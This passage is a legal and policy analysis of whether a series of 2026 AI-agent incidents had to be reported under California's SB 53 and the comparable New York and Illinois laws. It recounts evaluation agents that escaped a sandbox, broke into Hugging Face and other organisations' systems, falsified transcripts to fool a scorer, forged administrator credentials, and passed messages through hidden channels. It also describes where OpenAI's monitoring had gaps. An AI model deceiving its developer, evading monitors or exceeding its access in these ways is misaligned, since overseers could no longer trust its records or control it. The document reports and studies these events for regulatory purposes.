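|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an autonomous agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| Late July | Arnold and Llerena publish their analysis |
| Early August | OpenAI describes the message boards, and the compromise of its own systems, at the Black Hat security conference |
| 10 August | Cal OES tells the Assembly that the breach did not meet the threshold |
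| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their reports |
| 9 September | Pho publishes a statement by Cal OES defending the law's scope |

The order of events matters most for the falsified transcripts, because METR published its findings on them 16 days after the hearing. At least an outline of the 19 July events was probably public before Snow spoke, because OpenAI had mentioned them at Black Hat.

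### Were these frontier models?

The deception clause applies only to models above the computing threshold of 10^26 training operations. Arnold and Llerena treated both models in the attack as frontier models, which is probably correct. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not give the number of training operations in that comparison, so outsiders cannot use it to confirm that either model passed the threshold.

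At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was no secret that no company had met the law's thresholds when the legislature passed it. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Her statement about the thresholds conflicts with the view of outside analysts, who believed in October 2025 that at least one OpenAI model already met them. The rest of this analysis assumes that both of OpenAI's models met the thresholds.

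### Did the agents use deceptive techniques?

In July, one could reasonably argue that the agents had not behaved deceptively. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might have used every available means to solve their task, and that no public evidence showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

METR's findings resolve much of this objection. Replacing a command's output so that the transcript shows something false is deceptive by almost any definition. The evidence of intent is also unusually good, because the agents wrote down what they were trying to do. One proposed creating a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the scorer to find, meaning a false record of its run with the cheating left out.

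OpenAI could respond that the agents tested a deceptive technique without using it to deceive. Nobody would mistake "SPOOFTEST" for the command's real output, and METR found no falsified entry that helped an agent pass its task. A court might accept this distinction. But the clause refers to using deceptive "techniques" and does not require that anyone believe the result. The agents also rehearsed the technique because they hoped it would eventually let them fake a legitimate success.

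The attempts to get past OpenAI's automated security checks may be better evidence, though they attracted less attention. A faked health check gives the developer's own system false information to keep it from interfering. However, METR gives few details of individual cases, and an agent that considered faking a check may not have done so. A regulator would need the transcripts to establish how many agents faked one.

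### Were they trying to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring?

Much of the deception in July does not count under the clause because it was not aimed at the company that trained the models. For example, agents that broke into Hugging Face labelled malicious changes to its software as routine diagnostics. The labels were plainly deceptive, but Hugging Face did not train the models.

The scorer belonged to OpenAI, so an agent that tried to fool it was trying to mislead OpenAI about how it had obtained its answer. It should not matter that the agents were thinking about software and rarely about people. SB 53 refers to deception "against the frontier developer", and a company testing tens of thousands of agents at once can monitor most of them only by machine. If the clause covered only lies to employees, it would miss most of the deception that matters in practice.

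Whether a scorer is a form of monitoring is less clear. OpenAI could argue that it only measures ability. But the agents expected a check on whether they had followed the rules, which looks more like oversight than measurement. OpenAI had no such check. If the clause covers failed attempts, it arguably covers an attempt to subvert a monitor that didn't exist, because the agents' aim was the same. If it requires that a model actually subvert something, this part of the case fails.

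The transcripts were real, and investigators later depended on them. METR had to consider whether it could trust its evidence because agents had been altering it. The agents may have been targeting only the scorer, but they were working on a general method for falsifying the record a developer uses to learn what its agents have done.

The events of 19 July fit this part of the definition more easily. The agents presented forged administrator credentials to OpenAI's package service, which let them in. A forged credential is a false statement about who is asking for access, and access permissions are among the most obvious controls. OpenAI's best reply would be that this is ordinary hacking. Intruders routinely use false credentials, and if each case counted as deception, the clause would cover many break-ins by a model into its developer's systems. The legislature could have written a rule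 about unauthorised access by models, but it wrote one about deception. Still, the text does not exclude deception that is also hacking.

### Does the evaluation exclusion apply?

Press coverage treated the fact that the breach happened during an evaluation as settling whether it was reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. It also described reportable incidents as only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which omits the deception clause.

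Arnold and Llerena paid closer attention to the words "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of a specific target in a controlled environment. As far as they knew, it was not designed to test whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

METR's report supports the view that OpenAI did not build the test to provoke deception, although a developer with that aim might well use impossible tasks and a shared message board. The instructions forbade other routes to the flag, the tasks were impossible by accident, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which would be difficult to reconcile with a claim that the test was meant to produce them.

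OpenAI could make a better argument for the exclusion than the one in the press. It had removed safeguards and asked its models to hack, so it could say that breaking through barriers was broadly the behaviour it wanted to observe. This argument might cover the escape from the sandbox, but it is weaker for the falsified transcripts, because a company gains nothing from a hacking test whose record it cannot trust. The argument is also weaker for 19 July. Those agents were in evaluations too, but OpenAI has not suggested that it designed the evaluations to see whether they would take over its research systems.

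### Did the breach demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena thought this element would be the hardest to satisfy. They acknowledged that better hacking ability makes a catastrophe more likely, but said that most improvements in AI do too. The breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, which they considered far from a catastrophe on the scale the law describes.

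Their conclusion is strongest if the definition requires the agents' behaviour itself to have raised the risk. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they attacked a platform for sharing models and data rather than a hospital or a power grid. A few showed some restraint. One decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers, though it kept using stolen credentials. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, and it has since shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights.

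The case for reporting is much stronger if the behaviour only has to be evidence that the risk is higher than people had thought. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Both are listed routes to catastrophic risk, so only the scale of the possible harm is in dispute. The agents also behaved in ways that OpenAI's safety plans had evidently not allowed for. Hundreds cooperated without permission, most of those on the message board joined an attack on a real company, and none alerted a human. One of METR's investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a post written in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

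The falsified transcripts add to this evidence because a developer relies heavily on records of its models' behaviour to show that they are under control. Agents that can falsify those records, and that share the method with one another, make every later assurance from the developer less reliable. But the falsifications METR saw were tests, and the agents' limited success could also be evidence that OpenAI's records held up well.

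The events of 19 July probably matter more. They showed that agents could gain administrator control over part of the environment in which OpenAI develops and tests its models, and that a second research model would do this, not just the one behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says that the model behind the forged credentials came from the same family as Astra, its next model, but had different later training. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that within weeks the company announced that Astra had reached a safety threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. A billion dollars in damage is easier to connect to a model with that ability, if it also takes control of its developer's systems, than to an agent looking for clues about a test.

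None of this proves that OpenAI broke the law. Snow's conclusion remains defensible, but after the August reports it depends almost entirely on the risk test. In July a lawyer could have argued that no report was required because there was no evidence of concealment. That argument is no longer a good one, and the argument from the evaluation exclusion was always weak. A regulator who read the risk test as a question about evidence could reasonably decide that the two sets of events together were reportable.

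A definition that requires so much analysis is hard to apply within SB 53's reporting deadline of 15 days after a developer discovers an incident. If OpenAI discovered this one on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack, the period ended on 4 August. METR did not make the second of its three visits until 5 August, and it received most of its transcripts during the third visit. Arnold and Llerena had argued in July that officials need information to judge whether an event involved deception or increased risk, but that the law does not require a developer to send them any until it has settled both questions.

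### Break-ins without deception

A model can break into a real company without deceiving its developer, as incidents at Anthropic show. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the company had found three cases in which its Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. The models could reach those systems because an outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, not because they had escaped from a sandbox. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

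Pho reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. Unauthorised entry into another company's computers is not in itself a critical safety incident, and nothing in Guru's account suggests that anyone was injured or that Claude deceived Anthropic. She also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, which would be a separate reason the law did not cover its conduct.

### The state's defence and Senator Wiener's claim

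After METR published its findings, a Cal OES spokesperson told Pho that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true and sensible, since a law that required a report whenever someone stole an AI company's payroll data would overwhelm the agency with cases unrelated to frontier models. But in this incident the company's own models carried out the attack, and they had tampered with records of their own conduct. The quoted statement does not address the falsified transcripts or 19 July.

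It is not publicly known whether Cal OES reconsidered its view in light of the August reports, or whether OpenAI reassessed its own duty to file. OpenAI did not respond to Pho's request for comment. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company was in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that statement does not establish that it filed a report under SB 53. The state has since pursued the breach by other means, including a lawsuit in November. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called in August for the legislature to strengthen it.

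In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong. By September his emphasis had changed, and he was telling Pho that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it offered several ways to trigger a report.

The final text of SB 1047 gives his claim considerable support. It would have required developers to tell the Attorney General about an AI safety incident within 72 hours. An event qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of four ways. These included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The escape from the sandbox fits both descriptions. An incident did not have to involve deception, and the definition did not exclude evaluations.

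But SB 1047 also required an increased risk of critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. OpenAI could have argued, much as it could under SB 53, that breaking into Hugging Face did not increase that risk. SB 1047's test would have been easier to meet, because its damage threshold was half as high and the increase in risk did not have to be "material". Wiener's claim is therefore probably right, but the answer would still have depended on the risk test.

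The July 2025 version of SB 53 had no risk test in its deception clause, so the forged credentials and falsified transcripts would have made a strong case for reporting under that version.

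## How developers discover deceptive behaviour, and how late

SB 53's reporting period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, however long the behaviour behind it has been going on. In several of the 2026 incidents, AI agents misbehaved for days or months before their developer understood what was happening, and outsiders sometimes noticed first.

### What counts as discovery

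The California Legislature did not define "discovering", and a company usually learns of a problem gradually. A monitoring program raises an alert, an engineer reads the logs and becomes suspicious, a team establishes what the model did, and lawyers decide whether those facts meet the legal definition. Weeks can pass between the alert and the lawyers' decision, and any of these steps could arguably mark the date of discovery.

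An alert on its own is probably too early to count as discovery. Even accurate monitors raise many false alarms when they read huge numbers of records. Suppose a company's models produce a million records a day, ten of which show real deception. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the deceptive records and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. Someone has to sort through these alerts before the company has discovered much.

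The date when lawyers decide that an incident qualifies is probably too late to count as the date of discovery. The text gives some support for using it, because a developer must explain why an incident qualifies, which takes some legal analysis. But it would let a company postpone its deadline by not asking its lawyers. The act also allows a developer to amend its report if it discovers more after filing, so the legislature evidently expected some first reports to be incomplete. The most sensible date is when staff know the essential facts, even if the lawyers have not yet decided. That date is still hard to apply to the deception clause, because deciding whether catastrophic risk has materially increased takes judgement as well as logs.

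The months before the Hugging Face breach show how much the choice of date can matter. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the company's internal package service. According to CyberScoop, one of them did so by exchanging a forged administrator token for a genuine one, which is arguably deception aimed at the developer's controls. A monitoring tool flagged the activity the next day, but OpenAI let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings the company missed or did not act on. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the service.

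If the June activity was reportable and the alert of 27 June counted as discovery, OpenAI's report was due on 12 July, while its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, puts the deadline more than three weeks later. It is also unclear whether the late-May observation counted as discovery, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. Courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, but SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts.

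New York's wording leaves a developer less room to wait. Governor Hochul's signing memo, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only one trigger, the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. If a company never made that determination, the reporting deadline would never have started to run. The New York State Senate added a reasonable-belief trigger in the amended text. This test is objective because it depends on the facts the developer has, whatever the developer concludes from them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the added trigger among the differences between the California and New York laws. Illinois uses the same reasonable-belief test, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

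Under the New York test, the reporting period in OpenAI's case might have started in late June, once an engineer had investigated the alert and seen the forged token. But a log that nobody has read would not start it. In all three states, the period starts from something the developer has learned, and none of the triggers refers to what a careful developer should have known.

### No general duty to look

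SB 53's framework and reporting provisions do not directly require a developer to monitor its models for deception. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" a list of topics, including identifying critical safety incidents and managing the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. Legislative staff wrote in an early California State Assembly analysis that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

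The duty becomes firmer once a large developer makes a promise, because it must also comply with its own framework. A developer that commits to monitoring all its internal coding agents breaks the law if it leaves half of them unmonitored, but a violation is much harder to prove if it committed only to "appropriate" monitoring. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same topics, which discourages vague promises but sets no minimum. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold do not need a framework.

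Having to report what monitoring finds gives companies a reason to monitor less. Monitoring costs money, can slow down research and produces evidence that the company may have to send to the state. A company can legally avoid all of this by monitoring little, provided it hasn't committed to more in its framework. The evaluation exclusion removes a similar disincentive for tests designed to provoke deception, but it doesn't cover deception that a company finds in the records of its models' ordinary work.

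Companies do have other reasons to monitor. Agents that evade controls can damage the developer's own systems, and the company is embarrassed if a victim or an outside researcher finds the problem first. But these reasons are strongest for behaviour that leaves traces outside the company, such as a break-in. If a model falsifies internal research logs, outsiders will probably never find out, so the company risks less by not looking.

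This kind of reluctance allegedly affected OpenAI's investigation. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), four people familiar with the matter described resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, when some investigators wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation were false. Outsiders can't easily resolve the dispute, but a company that did behave this way would benefit under California's wording, because it would discover fewer incidents by investigating more narrowly.

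### What developers monitor

Developers can monitor a model's written reasoning, the actions it takes and the messages that agents send one another. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI described how it used all three. Before July, it ran automated monitors on the reasoning of models in many of its most advanced training runs and in "a significant majority" of its internal coding-agent use. The cybersecurity evaluations from which the agents escaped had neither these monitors nor the system that reviews agents' actions in OpenAI's public products. Staff later ran that system on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

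The failure was therefore largely one of coverage. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but during the investigation OpenAI used what it had learned to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current monitors include those improvements, their success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch something new. OpenAI calls its monitors "very effective" without stating how often they miss misbehaviour or raise false alarms. The phrase "a significant majority" is also too vague for an outsider to estimate how much internal use goes unmonitored.

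Messages between agents are harder to monitor because agents can use channels that nobody designed for communication. In OpenAI's package service, agents wrote their messages first as files and later as directory names. Serious unauthorised communication became more common over the course of one training run. The evidence was in the models' written reasoning, but OpenAI staff found the trend only when they reviewed the run's records after the breach.

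OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule could help a regulator date a discovery, since it should leave a record of who received an alert and what they concluded. A pause alone would not establish the date, because staff must also pause when they are unsure. Monitors also need accurate records, and some of the July agents had learned to falsify theirs.

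Testing is the other main way to find deception, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The problem may be worse for deception than for capabilities, because a model can pass any honesty test it recognises by behaving honestly during it.

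In July, OpenAI's agents knew they were in an evaluation and misbehaved to pass it. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models treated real companies' systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic had told them that the environment was simulated, but in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, it judged that they had discounted evidence to the contrary. A model's belief that it is being tested can therefore hide dangerous behaviour or encourage it, so developers cannot rely on tests alone. They also need to monitor ordinary use, which the state laws do not directly require.

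### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

OpenAI did not initially realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual use of credentials on its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during the investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

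It is still unclear how much OpenAI could have worked out earlier. That question was outside the agreed scope of METR's study. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local, which published Pho's reporting, that there was "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when".

The German website incident took much longer to discover. From May, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a wiki for programmers, as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had permission to use the web, so they did not need to escape from a sandbox. The researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. After they published their findings on 4 September,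 researchers found traces of agents on 12 more websites, according to Fortune (2026).

*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that moderators deleted the agents' pages in June, although it also says that nobody noticed until late August. The moderators had therefore seen the activity, though they may not have known who was behind it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks before the report came out. The researchers also saw repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees after the episode. OpenAI later confirmed the incident and classed it as misalignment, but did not disclose when it had learned of it, as Fortune (2026) notes.

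The missing date could matter legally because, if the incident was reportable and OpenAI discovered it before 20 August, the 15-day deadline had passed by the time the researchers published. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident publicly, and it promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

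Anthropic searched its old test logs after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July and disclosed its first three cases on 30 July, at most nine days after discovering them. That was fast, but the evidence was already in Anthropic's files, and Anthropic looked for it only after another company's incident. It disclosed a fourth case by 9 September.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that a Meta model, told to hack a fictitious company, broke into a real one whose website used the same name. The contractor Irregular had mistakenly given the model internet access, as it had in Anthropic's first three cases. Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported that there were three such companies.

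On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The table gives delays only where both dates are known. A dash means the date is unknown or the delay cannot be calculated.

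| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Made public | Delay from start | Concealment from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board and internet access | From 12 May | An OpenAI team, late May | Early August | About 2 weeks to first notice; about 12 weeks to disclosure | Not established |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days to identification; 10 days to OpenAI's disclosure | Yes, including falsified transcripts |
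| Compromise of OpenAI's research systems | 13–19 July | OpenAI, after an alert on 19 July | Early August | 6 days to discovery; about 3 weeks to disclosure | Forged credentials, which may count as deception |
| German website | May and June | Moderators, by June; outside researchers, late August; OpenAI's date unknown | 4 September | 14 to 18 weeks to disclosure | Agents shared ways to mask their behaviour; successful concealment not established |
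| Anthropic's four cybersecurity test cases | — | Anthropic found the first three in late July | 30 July to 9 September | — | None found |
| Claude model in a UK government test | — | The UK's AI Security Institute | By early August | — | Not established; the model targeted an outside programmer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip | July | — | 9 October | 10 to 14 weeks to disclosure | Not established; the false tip went to the police |
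| Meta's test case | — | — | By August | — | Not established |
| Google's test cases | — | — | September | — | Not established |

These delays are probably not typical of misbehaviour by AI models. The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually found and made public, and most of them affected an outside organisation that could have noticed. The table therefore probably misses deception that stayed within a developer's own systems.

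### Whether the models deceived their developers

The deception clause requires deception of the developer, which investigators have clearly documented only in the Hugging Face breach. The evidence in the German case is mixed. The agents shared methods for bypassing OpenAI's restrictions and avoiding detection, which suggests they intended to deceive the company. Yet about half of them used names that pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", on a public website. The agents also tried to evade the wiki's moderators, rather than OpenAI, by giving a backup page a name beginning with "ZZZ" so that a moderator deleting pages alphabetically would reach it last. To apply the clause, a regulator would need the agents' internal records to see whether any of them had used the shared methods to avoid detection by OpenAI's own monitoring.

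The model in the UK test was plainly deceptive. It created online profiles and used them to pressure a programmer into approving malicious code for an open-source project, but the programmer refused. The clause does not cover this deception because it was aimed at an outsider, and the testers worked for a government rather than for Anthropic. The false police tip was also aimed at an outsider, so it falls outside the clause unless the model hid it from Anthropic as well.

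Anthropic's four cases are the clearest example of serious misbehaviour that the clause does not cover. The company judged that its models had acted recklessly and were misaligned, but it found no attempt at concealment. If that is right, the clause cannot apply, however much damage the models might have done. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the finding is more credible because the company published the incidents when it could probably have kept at least some of them quiet. A more serious limitation is that reviewers can find concealment only if it leaves traces. Finding no evidence in the logs is reassuring only to the extent that the logs are complete and the models could not alter them.

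Deception can also come to light long after the incident it was part of. METR's evidence of falsified transcripts became public 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. OpenAI has not disclosed when its own staff first found the falsification. If they found it in August, the company could argue that in July it had discovered only a break-in, which SB 53 did not require it to report, and that the 15-day reporting period began when it learned of the deception.

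## What a state report contains and who may read it

A developer that decides an incident qualifies must report it to the state, but the report can be very short. SB 53's reporting section, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

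New York and Illinois use the same four items for their reporting forms. However, the sentence on what developers must disclose in the Illinois General Assembly's text lists only the first three, so a developer there could argue that it need not answer the question about internal use.

In the earlier example, a coding agent deletes records of its own commands during internal use. If its developer accepts that this meets every element of the deception clause, a minimal report would give the date, state that the agent, outside any evaluation, deleted records to avoid detection, assert that this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and confirm that the agent was in internal use. Two or three sentences would probably be enough, but they would leave the official who received them without most of what an investigator would want.

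| Not among the required items | What an official cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| The model's name or version | Whether the public is using the same model |
| The date of discovery | Whether the company reported on time |
| Prompts, logs and transcripts | Whether the company has described the behaviour accurately |
| How the company found the behaviour | Whether its monitoring worked or an engineer got lucky |
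| Safeguards in place at the time | Whether a safeguard failed or was never there |
| Remedies | Whether the model is still running, and with what access |

It is odd that the required items leave out the discovery date, because the deadline runs from discovery. If a company reports in June an incident that happened in February, it could be on time or three months late, and a reader could not tell which from the required items.

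The second item is the hardest to complete. A developer has to explain why an act of deception qualifies by addressing each element of the clause, including why the behaviour demonstrates a higher risk of catastrophe. These explanations, taken together, would be the best available evidence of how companies understand the clause. But the act sets no minimum level of detail, so a developer could just repeat the statutory language.

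Cal OES could add questions to its form, but the reporting section gives it no express power to require answers or documents. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to. If OpenAI had filed a report about the Hugging Face breach, the four items would not have required it to hand over any transcripts. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that the account OpenAI had promised to publish voluntarily would probably be more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53 (hearing transcript, CalMatters, 2026).

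### One incident, three deadlines

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and that legislative leaders negotiated the shorter period. In both states, the 72 hours start no later than when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

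All three states have a faster rule for emergencies. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority does not have to be the office that receives ordinary reports, so a local police force could learn of such an incident before Cal OES does.

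Illinois's delay until 2028 for safety frameworks and audits does not extend to incident reports, which developers must file from 1 January 2027.

Suppose all three laws cover the company with the log-deleting agent, and its engineers discover the deletions at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. The table shows when the company's reports are due in three scenarios.

| What staff know | California | New York | Illinois |
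|---|---|---|---|
| On 1 March they establish all the essential facts | 16 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| On 1 March they have enough for a reasonable belief, but they rule out a malfunction only on 10 March | 16 March or, if discovery requires confirmation, 25 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| On 1 March they also discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 9 a.m. on 2 March to an appropriate authority; 16 March to Cal OES | 9 a.m. on 2 March to an appropriate authority; 9 a.m. on 4 March to the new office | 9 a.m. on 2 March to an appropriate authority; 9 a.m. on 4 March to the agency and the Attorney General |

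The last row is based on the assumption that an emergency disclosure does not replace the ordinary report. California and New York make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the emergency rule, so a company could argue that one disclosure is enough. That would be a poor reading of a law meant to keep a specialised office informed, and a cautious company would make both disclosures.

In the simplest version, officials in New York and Illinois receive the report 12 days before California's deadline. In the second version, the gap could be three weeks. A company that has already written a report for two states gains little by holding it back from a third, so California may receive reports sooner once the other laws take effect, though SB 53 does not require this.

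A shorter deadline also produces a less complete report. OpenAI identified its agents as the Hugging Face attackers on 20 July 2026. If the New York law had been in force and the 72 hours had started then, a report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement. It might have contained little more than the announcement, because METR had not yet examined the bulk of the transcripts. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 stated that reporting should ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". A 72-hour report followed by a full one would serve both aims. But amendments are optional in all three states, so officials may get an early account that the company never completes.

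### The portal and the people who may use it

Cal OES's web page on SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs developers to a secure portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The centre is part of the division headed by Jonathan Snow, who testified at the August hearing. The portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents and the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers must file periodically.

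Members of the public can use the portal too, and New York and Illinois must provide a similar channel. This could matter because outsiders noticed several of the 2026 incidents before the developer noticed or disclosed them. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German website, for example, had evidence that no state agency is known to have had.

Outsiders are nevertheless poorly placed to report deception. People filling in the form are asked why the incident qualifies, which depends on whether the model deceived its developer, whether it did so during an evaluation, and sometimes how many operations its training used. The researchers in the German case could see what the agents had posted, but not whether the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI. A member of the public can report the visible behaviour and leave the legal questions to the state, but the state may never consider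 them, because under all three laws officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

A developer's employees can see far more than the public can. They have separate protections when they report dangers or violations, but the reporting section does not bar them from using the portal as members of the public.

### Who reads a report in California

Cal OES must review each developer's report. The act does not define a review, and it does not require Cal OES to reply to the company, investigate or reach a conclusion. Snow told the August hearing that the Cybersecurity Integration Center was still establishing standard operating procedures so that the state would have "clear response options". The reporting duty had been in force for seven months by then. The centre had briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 after the summer's incidents, and planned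 further meetings.

Cal OES must restrict "any reports related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know. This rule appears next to the provision on periodic risk summaries and may have been written only for them, but its wording also covers an incident report in which the developer answers yes to the fourth question. Much of the deception that developers can detect happens in internal use, so fewer officials may see reports of it than see other reports.

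After its review, Cal OES may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The Attorney General may do the same. Before sharing a report, both offices must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The act lists no considerations in favour of sharing, such as the severity of the incident or the chance that another agency could help.

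Cal OES also has no duty to send a report to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over a violation. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring developers to report to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider forwarding them to the Attorney General.

Neither California's nor Illinois's list of recipients clearly includes regulators in other states or in Europe. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to cover regulators elsewhere. If the company in the March example missed California's deadline, New York could alert Cal OES, but Cal OES probably could not alert New York to a missed deadline there.

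The public does not see the reports. Critical safety incident reports submitted under the section, apparently including those from members of the public, are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so Cal OES can refuse a journalist who asks for one. Shortly before the act took effect, CalMatters (2025) observed that the act's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". A developer can still publish its own report, and an outside researcher can publish the evidence behind a complaint.

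There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If an agent escaped through an unrepaired software flaw, attackers could learn from the report how to use the flaw, and a company that expects its report to be made public will disclose less. But secrecy also prevents other developers from learning about the incident. OpenAI's public announcement of its own incident led Anthropic to search its old test logs, where it found three break-ins. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have prompted that search, and nothing in SB 53 requires the state to warn other companies when a report reveals a danger they may share.

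### New York's new office

New York's reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. Large frontier developers will fund the office in proportionate shares. They must also give it three contacts responsible for receiving its questions, so it will know whom to ask for more detail when a report is only two sentences long. The provision on contacts does not expressly require an answer.

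The office's power to make rules is the largest difference from California. The New York State Senate's text lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency, and Morrison Foerster also reads the act as letting the office impose such requirements. The office could use this power to ask for most of what the four items omit, such as the model's identity, the date of discovery and the measures taken afterwards. The law's examples, which are not exhaustive, include "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". The punctuation makes it unclear whether this means information that a company provides after an incident or only plans for sharing such information.

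New York's confidentiality rules favour sharing more than California's do. The state's office has discretion to pass a report to another part of government, and the suggested factors include the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need for coordination. It "may" consider trade secrets and security, whereas Cal OES must. The reports are exempt from New York's public-records law, and remain so after the office passes them on. That protection is limited when the recipient is a federal agency, because federal law governs what the agency must release.

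### What an annual summary can reveal

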